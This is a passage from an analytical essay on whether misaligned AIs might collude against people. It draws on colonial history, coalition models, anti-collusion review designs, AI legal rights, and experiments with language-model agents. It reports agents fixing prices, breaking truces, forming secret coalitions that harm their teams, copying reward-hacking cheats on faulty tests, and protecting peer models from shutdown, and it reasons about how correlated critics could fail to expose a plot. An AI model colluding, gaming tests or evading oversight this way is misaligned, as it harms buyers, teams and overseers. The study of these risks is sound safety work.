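In the discussion of Dai's 2019 post, Daniel Kokotajlo, another writer of *AI 2027*, compared people's position to that of the nations Europeans colonized. Europeans fought each other constantly, yet divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo imagined a Native American who expected the laws that kept the peace among Europeans to protect the tribe too, and who would have been disastrously wrong. Ruthenis's story relies on the same history.

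One of Ruthenis's readers objected that colonization was mostly a race between competitors who cooperated little. Native nations chose sides, and their choices seem to have mattered. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot. Ruthenis replied by asking how often a colonized people had ended up better off by playing both sides. The historical record supports parts of both positions.

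#### Africa

The partition of Africa is the best example in support of Kokotajlo's argument. Fourteen states, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire, took part in the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. They met partly to set rules for claiming African territory, so that the colonial powers would not fight one another. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, they consulted no African representatives.

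But the delegates did not divide Africa among themselves in Berlin. *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024) traces the history of all 107 borders between African countries. By 1887, only 31% existed in any form, and only 7% were final. The colonial powers settled most of the rest through separate negotiations over the following decades.

Those negotiations gave African rulers some influence. The Europeans agreed that a power that had a recognized treaty with a ruler could claim all of that ruler's territory. British agents signed an average of 0.9 treaties a year with African rulers between 1808 and 1883, and 59 a year over the next decade. To defend their claims, European governments had to find out where each ruler's territory ended, and they learned much of this from Africans. Paine and colleagues found that precolonial African states directly affected 47 of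 the 107 borders. Germany, for instance, pushed to replace a straight line with the actual western limits of the Rwandan kingdom, because that gave Germany more land.

African rulers could influence where a border ran, but seldom whether a European power would rule them. In the newer treaties, they gave up control of their foreign relations. The treaties were useful to Europeans mainly as evidence in disputes with one another. By 1902, European powers claimed 90% of Africa's interior. Two AIs dividing the world might likewise consult people, and even keep some human boundaries because those were easy to agree on, without giving people a share.

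#### Siam and the Haudenosaunee

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina and never became a colony, but it still lost a great deal of territory. France blockaded Bangkok in 1893 and forced Siam to give up Laos. Murti's thesis describes how Britain and France tried and failed to create a buffer state between their possessions, then agreed in 1896 to guarantee the independence of the Menam valley, Siam's heartland. This agreement left the outer provinces unprotected. The US government's Country Studies volume on Thailand records that Siam surrendered Battambang and Siem Reap to France in 1907 and its claims to four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In return for the Malay states, Siam got a large railroad loan and legal jurisdiction over British subjects in the country.

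Historians disagree about why Siam stayed independent. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) observes that historians of empire and historians of Southeast Asia tend to explain it differently. The Country Studies account emphasizes Siam's usefulness as a buffer between two empires. *Survival through Reforms* (Haggard and Kang, 2025) mainly credits reform, and Works in Progress' *Why Thailand was never colonized* adds diplomacy and careful management of the country's image. These accounts are compatible, because a buffer keeps rivals apart only if its government can control its territory and keep its agreements, and reform would have helped Siam do both. The National Archives in Britain credits both great-power rivalry and Siamese diplomacy, but notes that Siam had limited control over its foreign relations, economy and courts.

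The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a confederacy of Native nations between French Canada and the English colonies. In 1701 they made peace with France and its Native allies, renewed their alliance with England, and promised to stay neutral in wars between the two. They didn't always stay neutral, but for about six decades both empires had reason to court them with gifts and trade because their warriors could affect the outcome of a war. After Britain conquered Canada in 1760, its commander cut back the gifts. When Britain made peace with the United States in 1783, it gave up its claim to Haudenosaunee land in a treaty that didn't mention them.

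Siam and the Haudenosaunee did better because they had something that two rivals continued to want and that neither could easily take. By contrast, a European power could get what it wanted from an African ruler with a single signature. The Haudenosaunee's leverage shrank once one of the rivals was gone. Such success was also rare, and Works in Progress estimates that only a handful of countries escaped European colonization.

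AIs currently need people to run power plants, make chips and repair machines. That need could protect people while it lasts, but robots might eventually do the work. Colonizers often had an economic reason to keep the people they conquered alive, but AIs might not. Still, a party with no say can get something. Bayesian Investor points out that cats have persuaded people to feed them and often to pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to spay cats, and cats can't influence that decision.

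In one respect, people start from a much stronger position than any colonized nation did, because they train AI systems, can keep copies of them, and can erase a system's memory and repeat a negotiation. African rulers had no such control over European envoys. The colonial record is therefore a better guide to what might happen after people lose that control than to how they might lose it.

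## What could lead an AI to side with people instead?

Just as Britain and France each had a use for an independent Siam, a misaligned AI could have selfish reasons to keep people in power. It might doubt that enough other AIs would join a plot, or fear that its partners would turn on it once people were gone. It might gain more by trading with people than by helping to overthrow them, or expect a penalty for joining an attempt. In the joining rule, the first two reasons lower p and q, and profitable trade raises h × r. The worst outcome in the rule is getting nothing, and a penalty would make a failed attempt worse than that.

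### Plots that need many accomplices

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Eric Drexler argues that people can safely use AI systems they don't trust, as long as the systems can't easily conspire. He imagines people splitting up a large task, as a big organization does. Several competing models propose plans, other models look for faults in them, and people choose one. Specialized systems then carry out the plan in small steps. Together, the systems could do superintelligent work without any single system having to run the whole process or have lasting goals of its own.

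A model that proposed a treacherous plan would need the critics to keep quiet about it. Drexler lists six conditions that make such collusion easier, along with the opposite conditions, which make it harder.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many have to take part |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | A single refusal ruins it |
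| The systems have similar histories and goals | They differ, and some have opposed goals |
| Any system can talk to any other | Messages pass only through a few channels |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decides once and sees little |
| They all understand the situation, and know that the others do | They lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler thinks developers would often choose the harder conditions for ordinary reasons. Anyone who wants reliable answers has reason to ask several different models and have others check the results.

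Suppose each critic has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 35% with ten critics and 12% with twenty. But adding systems makes a plot easier if the plot needs only some of them. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being willing to join, and any five could carry out the plot. The chance that at least five are willing is about 0.2% with ten systems and about 57% with fifty. Dictators often purge their inner circles for a similar reason, since a larger circle gives plotters more people to recruit. Adding systems therefore helps when one honest critic can expose a bad plan, but it may increase the danger when a minority could seize power.

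The first calculation also assumes that the critics decide independently. If all twenty reason alike, they may all keep quiet, and the chance of that is still 90%. Yudkowsky relied on this kind of link between decisions in his 2022 reply to Drexler. He argued that twenty superintelligences would find a way to cooperate if they could all do better by it, however carefully people had arranged for them to betray one another. Each could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough.

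Drexler answered that dismissing the whole approach would take something like a theorem. He claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that would fail don't refute him. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody was likely to produce a formal proof, and that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a traitor. Drexler is right about the logic, but a developer still has to know which arrangements work before relying on one. For example, copies of one model might well collude, and a commenter pointed out that nobody yet knew how to prevent it. Drexler would count the copies as a single source of advice.

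The two also disagree about what a superintelligent system would be. Yudkowsky pictures agents that pursue goals over time, while Drexler pictures tools that people start up for one task. A tool that keeps no memory of a question has little to gain from a long plot. Both kinds are possible, so much depends on which kind developers build. Many of today's agents keep memories, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Drexler's conditions are therefore easier to meet in a review process designed for safety than in the economy as a whole.

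Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate with one another, but he asked how people could use such AIs to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using them to design and build defenses while people still controlled most of the world's resources. Other AIs would plan simulated attacks to find weak points. Yudkowsky thought it less dangerous to build one system that thinks only about a single engineering problem, because AIs that check each other for deception have to become good at thinking about deception.

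### People as a counterweight

An AI that expects a plot to succeed still has to think about what its partners will do afterward. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this problem for groups such as military juntas in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their basic model, any group with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else. The survivors can then do the same to one another, and nobody can make a binding promise not to.

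Suppose three rulers have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so any two of them have more than half and can remove the third. But the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and could remove the weaker. For instance, if the two strongest rulers removed the weakest, the ruler with 5 would then remove the ruler with 4. The weaker partner in every pair can foresee this and refuses to join, so all three stay in power.

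Now suppose people have a power of 3 and two misaligned AIs have 4 and 5. The weaker AI could help the stronger one get rid of people, but the stronger one would then remove it too. The weaker AI does better to keep people around, even if it cares nothing about them. People don't need to be nearly as strong as either AI, but they do need a power of at least 1, the gap between the two AIs. With less than that, the stronger AI would have more than half of the total and could remove both of the others.

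The protection also disappears if the AIs are equally strong. If each has a power of 4, they can remove people together, and neither has the majority it would need to remove the other afterward. AIs that were roughly equal might feel almost as safe, because a fight between them would be risky. The model leaves out this risk because it assumes that the stronger side always wins and loses nothing by fighting. People therefore benefit when the gap in power between the AIs is large enough to worry the weaker one but smaller than people's own power. Keeping rival laboratories evenly matched could close that gap and remove the weaker AI's reason to protect people.

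The result changes again if a fourth party with a power of 10 joins the original three. Those three have a combined power of 12, so they can remove the newcomer, and they are safe with one another afterward for the reason already given. If the newcomer is a powerful AI and people are one of the three, people gain two AI allies against it. But if people are the party with 10, the three AIs can safely remove them, even though people are the strongest single party. To be protected, people would need a power of at least 12, as much as the three AIs combined.

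All of this assumes that promises aren't binding. If the AIs with 4 and 5 could bind themselves to a fixed division, the weaker one would no longer need to fear the stronger, and both would gain by removing people. Merging into one successor would have the same effect. People are therefore most useful as a counterweight during any period when AIs are strong enough to threaten people but can't yet make reliable agreements with each other. An AI might also side with people if it could make a binding agreement with them, but people would need a way to bind themselves too.

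The weaker AI might also expect to disappear whichever side won, because developers routinely retire old models. Helping people would then be a poor way to survive unless they gave it some lasting place in the world.

### Living under the same law

Robin Hanson thinks law could provide such a place. *Prefer Law To Values* compares choosing what kind of AIs to build with choosing a country to move to. Emigrants would want to sell their skills, buy what they like at low prices, and live without much fear of theft or violence. Few would look for a country full of weak or stupid people, or study surveys of its inhabitants' values. Hanson concludes that if AIs get what they want mainly through voluntary trade, what they want doesn't matter much.

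In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson also advises people to live and work among the machines and to use similar institutions to keep the peace among both. Many alliances would then include both people and AIs. For example, an AI that ran a shipping company with human partners would share interests with them against the people and AIs at a rival company, so it would have less reason to see all AIs as its own side.

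Barnett comes to a similar conclusion in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He doubts that any one AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise, and expects misaligned AIs to join society and campaign for legal rights. People who hold this view often argue that AIs that could easily overpower people would also have little to fear from them, and could become far richer by honest work. These AIs would also have property of their own to protect. If a government seized the savings of everyone over 80, younger people would worry that it would eventually take theirs too. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it might have the same worry about a law that let the more capable take property from the less capable.

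*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* starts from the idea that a stronger party gains by taking someone's property if the property is worth more to it, after subtracting the cost of taking it, than anything the owner would produce with it. Suppose some land is worth 100 to an AI, and its human owners would use it to produce goods worth 30 to the AI. The AI gains by taking the land if doing so costs less than 70. Law can raise that cost, because other AIs may punish the thief or refuse to trade with it.

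Dai objected to Hanson that AIs might merge, which would undo this protection. A single merged AI would have no neighbors to alarm by stealing from people, so the main deterrent to theft would disappear. The usual reply is that today's AIs cannot merge, and that AIs will get better at coordinating only gradually. When people hand over most decisions, AIs may be only somewhat better at coordinating than people are. People might also notice in time to respond that power is becoming more concentrated.

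That reply makes a sudden uprising seem less likely, but an AI could obey the law for years and stop once it no longer needed to. Hanson's hope therefore requires that the laws AIs find useful early on still restrain them much later, and nobody has evidence on whether they would. Even if people's property were secure, it wouldn't give them much influence. If AIs owned 99.99% of the universe and people owned the rest, people could be far richer than today and still have almost no say in what happened to most of it.

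### The right to make contracts

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) turns the case for trade into a legal proposal. It starts from present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. Being replaced would keep the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down quickly. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each does best to disable the other first.

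Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with further penalties would add little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down would also do little, because the AI would doubt that people would still honor the right as the AI became more capable, and because whatever the AI gained from the right would be a loss for people.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They have in mind billions of small bargains between people and AIs, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each bargain makes both sides a little better off, and war would end all future bargains. They don't expect people and AIs to sign a contract promising not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it.

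A small calculation shows how this could change the incentives. Take the earlier first-strike game (45 each if both wait, 20 each if both strike, 55 and 10 if only one strikes), but let the players be people and an AI. Now suppose that peace also brings each side future trade worth T. If p is the chance that the other side waits, waiting is worth

(45 + T)p + 10(1 − p),

and striking is worth 55p + 20(1 − p). Waiting is better when p is greater than 10/T. If trade is worth 100, each side needs only a little more than a 10% chance that the other will wait. If trade is worth 15, it needs about 67%, and if trade is worth 10 or less, it always does better to strike. Trade can therefore make peace a sensible choice, but each side would still strike if it was sure that the other would.

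Trade depends on people having something an AI wants to buy. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell even if AIs were better than them at every job, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can use an hour on a computer chip either to do research worth 100 or to steer a robot that maintains its servers, which is worth 5. If people will maintain the servers for 2, the AI gains by paying them and using the chip for research, even if it would do the maintenance better.

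That works as long as chips are scarce. If the AI could build another chip and robot that did the job for 1, people would have to accept less than 1 or lose the work, and they might not be able to live on so little. Human workers can't be multiplied like that, so experience with trade between countries may be a poor guide. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade won't restrain every AI. They focus on "moderately powerful" ones, which people can't reliably control but which would still take a serious risk by fighting. A much stronger AI might need nothing from people.

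Goldstein's own work on war raises some of the best objections. Growing AI power creates a commitment problem, and people and AIs may also lack obvious limits that both can respect in a conflict. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or stop at a border, but an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so comparable limits are hard to find. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities, giving AIs some physical territory, and letting them take part in democratic politics. Territory and votes could make AIs easier to bargain with, but also better able to act together against people.

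Contract rights could have the same drawback, because AIs could use them to hire one another and pool their money with the help of human courts. Goldstein describes how AI collective action might grow from strikes at companies that employ AI workers into tax-funded AI police forces. In the trade model, AIs are one side and people are the other, so it doesn't show that an AI would rather trade with people than with other AIs. It does suggest that joining a coalition could be risky for an AI with property and contracts under human law, since it could lose them if the coalition overthrew the courts.

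### Rewards for informing

People could also pay an AI for a specific service, such as admitting that it is misaligned or exposing a plot. Forethought and Redwood Research have both proposed deals with misaligned AIs. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) models its approach on the law on cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree not to compete.

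In many countries, the first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment, so each member worries that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN revealed a cartel of European manufacturers and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. In 2016 the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving immunity to the first AI that reports a plot it belongs to, with smaller benefits for those that report later. An AI that reports others could earn a bounty once someone has confirmed the accusation.

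Suppose an AI would gain 10 from a successful plot and lose 20 if its partner reported it. Let x be the chance that the partner reports. Keeping quiet is worth 10(1 − x) − 20x, or 10 − 30x. If reporting first brings immunity but no reward, it is worth 0, so the AI reports when x is above one-third. A bounty of 4 lowers this threshold to one-fifth. People can therefore break up a plot by making the partners only a little suspicious of each other.

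Takeover plots are harder to break up this way because the AI could gain so much from them. If a successful plot would gain it 1,000 and everything else stayed the same, the AI would report only if it thought its partner was at least 98% likely to report. People can raise the bounty, but they can't raise the penalty much beyond shutting the AI down. Cartel law works on companies that don't expect to abolish the courts if they succeed in dividing a market.

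An AI that informs on others may also fear revenge. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee for programs that set prices. The first program to leave a cartel and cut its price is guaranteed compensation if the others cut theirs to punish it. Each program then has reason to leave before the others do, and in theory the cartel collapses without anyone having to pay. A similar promise might protect an AI informer, as long as people still had the power to keep it.

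Rewards could lead AIs to make false accusations against competitors, or to take turns colluding and confessing to collect the money. An AI might also have picked up a habit during training of colluding without recognizing it as collusion, in which case it would not know it had anything to confess. Idowu and colleagues therefore warn against relying on rules that assume an AI knows it is breaking them.

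### Rules with penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalties could stop language models from colluding in a simulated market. Two companies, each run by a model, sold the same two products. Each round, they chose how much of each product to make, and the price fell as the total quantity rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. The models could see the results of up to 30 past rounds and keep notes, but couldn't message each other.

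Companies in such a market can collude without communicating if each leaves one product to the other. The experiment builds on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, and that study's figures show that this collusion is more profitable than competing. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity. Each company could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product was different for each company. If both compete for both products, each company earns about 1,444 a round and buyers pay about 63 a unit. If each makes only its cheaper product, it earns 1,800 and buyers pay 70.

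Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the models tried to maximize profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion. In the third, software enforced a public set of rules, first with warnings and then with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The software could also suspend a company from the market. A company that went back to competing with the others could earn credits toward lower fines. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how much further the companies divided the market than they would have under competition.

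| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion (a score of 4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made almost no difference on average. When both companies used GPT-5 Mini, the score rose from 2.9 to 3.6 with the ban, although this comes from only 15 runs per condition. The enforced rules reduced collusion for every pair of models, but they worked by punishing the models often, not just by telling them what was forbidden. Of the 90 runs, 81 included at least one warning or penalty, and the software issued 427 fines in all.

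The fines may not explain the whole improvement, because models under the enforced rules also received an updated notice about their standing every round, while the written ban never changed. The software punished companies for much the same signs of market division that the researchers used to score collusion, so a model could have learned to avoid those signs and kept prices high some other way. The fall in profits gives some reason to doubt that many did.

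The experiment also partly tested Drexler's claim that varied systems find it harder to collude. With no rules, pairs of different models scored 3.2 on average and pairs of the same model scored 3.0, so mixing models from different companies didn't reduce collusion. But other conditions on Drexler's list favored collusion, because there were only two players, they had the same goal, and they could watch each other round after round. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which language models colluded less when there were more of them and they were more varied. Variety may reduce collusion more when the systems also have different jobs and goals.

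According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, penalties should work when the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least as large as the gain from colluding. In Lin's market, dividing the products brings each company about 356 extra a round, so a penalty with a 50% chance of being imposed must be at least about 712. The software in the experiment could always collect its fines because the models had no way to resist. AIs that took over the world would never have to pay, so any penalty would have to be imposed before they succeeded. Penalties could still discourage smaller acts of collusion, which might otherwise teach AIs which partners to trust.

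Another advantage of cartel law is that companies and their managers can't easily take on new identities. An Australian court fined the waste company Bingo Industries AU$30 million for fixing prices and banned its former chief executive from managing companies for five years. By contrast, a developer could respond to a ban on one model by releasing a slightly altered copy under a new name. Fining the developer would avoid this problem and give it a reason to prevent collusion. But Idowu and colleagues worry that this could be unfair when nobody programmed the AIs to collude, and that harsh penalties could discourage AIs from cooperating in useful ways.

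Governments also fight cartels by helping new competitors enter the market. Three French mobile companies avoided selling cheap plans until a fourth company arrived in 2012, and then each launched a low-cost brand to keep its customers. New AIs that had not agreed to a coalition's terms could disrupt it in the same way. That would work only while people could still decide which AIs to build, because a coalition that controlled the data centers could keep newcomers out.

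## Do AI agents collude in experiments?

The closest experimental parallel to two AIs dividing the world is two companies splitting a market by taking one product each. Both companies gain at the expense of buyers, who have no say in the arrangement.

### Dividing a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested penalties in a simulated market taken from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024). In the 2024 experiment, two copies of the same model each ran a company for 50 rounds. They could see the results of the last 15 rounds and keep notes, but they couldn't contact each other. They were instructed to maximize profit, but were not told to collude and had no hint of when the game would end.

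If the companies competed, each would sell about 64% of the units of the product it makes more cheaply. In a run with GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as typical, each company instead became the only seller of one product. Economists measure buyers' benefit as the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. In this run, buyers got about 73% of the benefit that competition would have given them. A perfect division of the market would have left them with 67%.

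The companies never returned to a product they had given up, although a company could at first have earned about 200 more than its usual 1,800 a round by also selling some of its rival's product. If the rival responded by competing for both products, the company would lose the extra 356 a round it earned from dividing the market. A divided market is therefore easy to maintain, because the temptation to break the deal is small and the victim can retaliate at once. Two AIs dividing the world would be much more tempted to break their deal if a surprise attack could leave the victim unable to respond.

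A small cost difference was enough to determine which company got which product. When one company could make a product for 49 and the other for 50, competition would have split the sales almost evenly, but two companies run by GPT-4.1 still colluded. AIs with different goals might divide resources just as easily. For example, an AI that makes paperclips might take the steel and leave the data centers to an AI that calculates pi.

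Lin and colleagues suggest that the models understood that a return would provoke retaliation, but the models may simply have stopped trying other options. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, points out that economists have seen simple learning programs reach apparently collusive outcomes because they explored too little. Many of the six models Lin and colleagues tested divided the market, but only a few cut production enough to hurt buyers. Newer models also colluded. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and half of their runs without rules ended in severe collusion.

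### Keeping prices high

Sellers with only one product each can collude by all charging more than they would under competition. Lee describes a 2024 test of this by Fish and colleagues, who told pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximize long-run profit. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and the agents mentioned a fear of price wars in their written plans. Small changes in the instructions' wording affected how far prices rose.

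Lee extended the experiment to four sellers and to cheap models from four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each market ran for 200 rounds, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The sellers saw one another's past prices but couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention coordination. Each unit cost 1.00 to make. Competition would bring the price to about 1.33, while four sellers acting as one company would charge about 2.05.

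The sellers could earn extra profit by acting as one company, and Lee measured how much of it they captured. Four Claude sellers captured 79%, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers captured none, but only because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers. The successful groups resisted a much larger temptation than sellers faced in Lin's market. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn about 70% more that round, compared with 11% more for selling a rival's product in Lin's market.

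Mixing models from different developers made no consistent difference to how much they colluded, but it did affect who profited. Gemini sellers opened with the highest prices, but in mixed markets they earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini lowered its price in response to only about one in five new price cuts. An AI that made the first concession to start a coalition could be exploited in the same way, so each AI might wait for another to go first.

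*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports several ways to weaken collusion. The AI sellers ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers instructed "patient" sellers to maximize profit over a long period and "impatient" ones to care mainly about the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| Two impatient sellers | About 0% |
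| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

These results support parts of Drexler's list of conditions that make collusion harder. The sellers colluded less when they cared about different periods, when one of them saw less, and when there were five of them. But groups of three charged more than pairs, and using a smaller model for one seller changed almost nothing, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Lee's four Claude sellers also colluded heavily, so having more sellers doesn't guarantee competition. Using models of different sizes or from different developers looks like a weak safeguard by itself.

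Restricting what the models see may work better. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. Models that saw their rival's past prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Models that received a summary of their own profits, and revised their pricing plan only every 25 rounds, moved toward competitive prices when they played each other. Companies would have little reason to choose the more competitive arrangement if it earned them less.

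### Making deals and breaking them

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated an auction in which language models played both the buyers and the sellers. The sellers colluded much more when they could message one another, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. Groups that mixed different models were not always less prone to collude than groups using only one model.

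The testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which AI models manage competing vending-machine businesses. Each model tries to make as much money as it can and can email its competitors to make explicit deals. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels, though less than earlier models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one of the three to initiate price fixing. In other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

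A later test had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognized at one point that fixing prices could break US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar schemes, including proposals to set price floors or split up the products. Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

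So the models readily proposed deals but were much less reliable about keeping them. An AI that knew its partner had this record would have good reason to set q, the chance that the partner keeps its word, well below 1. But Andon Labs ran these simulations only a few times, and when one side broke a truce, the other lost only some sales. The AIs might behave differently if each one's survival depended on the agreement.

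### A coalition inside a team

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents whose job was to cooperate on scheduling meetings, sharing out software tasks, or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. The agents discussed the problem, and then each chose what to do. In some teams, the researchers put a few agents in a secret coalition with its own communication channel and told them to maximize the coalition's reward. Because the researchers gave them this objective, the results for these coalitions show how well models carry out a plot, not whether they would start one.

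Nakamura and colleagues measure the damage by regret, the gap between a team's result and the best it could have achieved. If the best way of sharing out the tasks is worth 100 points to the team and the agents settle on one worth 88, the team's regret is 12. Each agent also has its own regret, which is how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. A coalition's advantage is how much lower its members' regret is than that of the other agents. If each member could have earned one more point and each of the other agents four more, the advantage is 3. The researchers also had a separate language model rate the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

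The comparison team had the same problem but only a public channel. Coalitions instructed to collude gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models. Some models discussed collusion in detail but then made ordinary choices, so someone reading only the messages could overestimate how effective a plot was.

How much a coalition harmed the team depended on its members and its instructions. In the hospital task, teams without a private objective had a regret of 0.04–0.09, where 0 is the best possible result. A coalition that included the agent in charge of supplies could usually gain an advantage while regret stayed in that range, so a manager who watched only the team's total might miss the coalition. When the researchers told such a coalition to damage the team regardless of its own reward, regret rose to 0.16–0.30. Coalitions without the supply agent were less effective because they controlled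 less.

Nakamura and colleagues also gave two agents a private channel without any private objective. They call the result "unprompted collusion", but the evidence for it is weak. The average rating for collusive messages rose by about half a point, but the pair's average advantage didn't rise reliably. It went up with 11 of the 19 models, close to what coin flips would produce. In one of the paper's example messages, an agent claims a task and suggests that its partner pick another so that they don't duplicate work, which most people would call good teamwork.

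In a larger follow-up with GPT-4.1 mini, the private channel did give the pair a small advantage. But the researchers had picked this model because its first results were unusually strong, and they describe the finding as exploratory. The channel also gave the pair an extra opportunity to coordinate, which might have helped them even if the channel hadn't been secret.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also join in wrongdoing without any private objective, by copying one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models, fixing each experiment's design and analysis in advance. The agents wrote code for problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain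 why if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent would fail the faulty test or report it.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence explaining how the system accepted code. In a direct test, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 that didn't read it.

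In later rounds, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. For most of the other experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat and changed one detail at a time. About 96% of agents copied a cheat that was labeled as accepted in the record, and 68% still copied it if the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated.

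Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early enough. In one experiment, where the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they got no warning. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. On a different problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

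The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found a different pattern in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. So one developer's models may not be consistently more resistant than another's.

Vaid's agents made no deal with one another, and a cheater gained nothing when its teammates copied it. Many agents wrote that the cheat was permissible because it had already been accepted, and the cheat also showed them code that would pass. Such copying is still a problem for plans that rely on AIs to check one another. Extra critics add little protection if they don't decide independently, and in Vaid's experiments, seeing one teammate's choice could change what most agents did. The effect of early warnings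 suggests that one honest critic could also influence the rest, provided it speaks before the system approves the bad work.

### Do models protect or favor other models?

An AI might also help another AI without being offered anything in return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Kahn (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. A team led by Dawn Song asked each model to evaluate another model at a fictional company, or to manage the files that contained it. Doing the job faithfully would lead the company to shut the other model down. Nobody told the model being tested to protect its peer. It learned only how the two had worked together before, and the researchers varied whether that history was good or bad.

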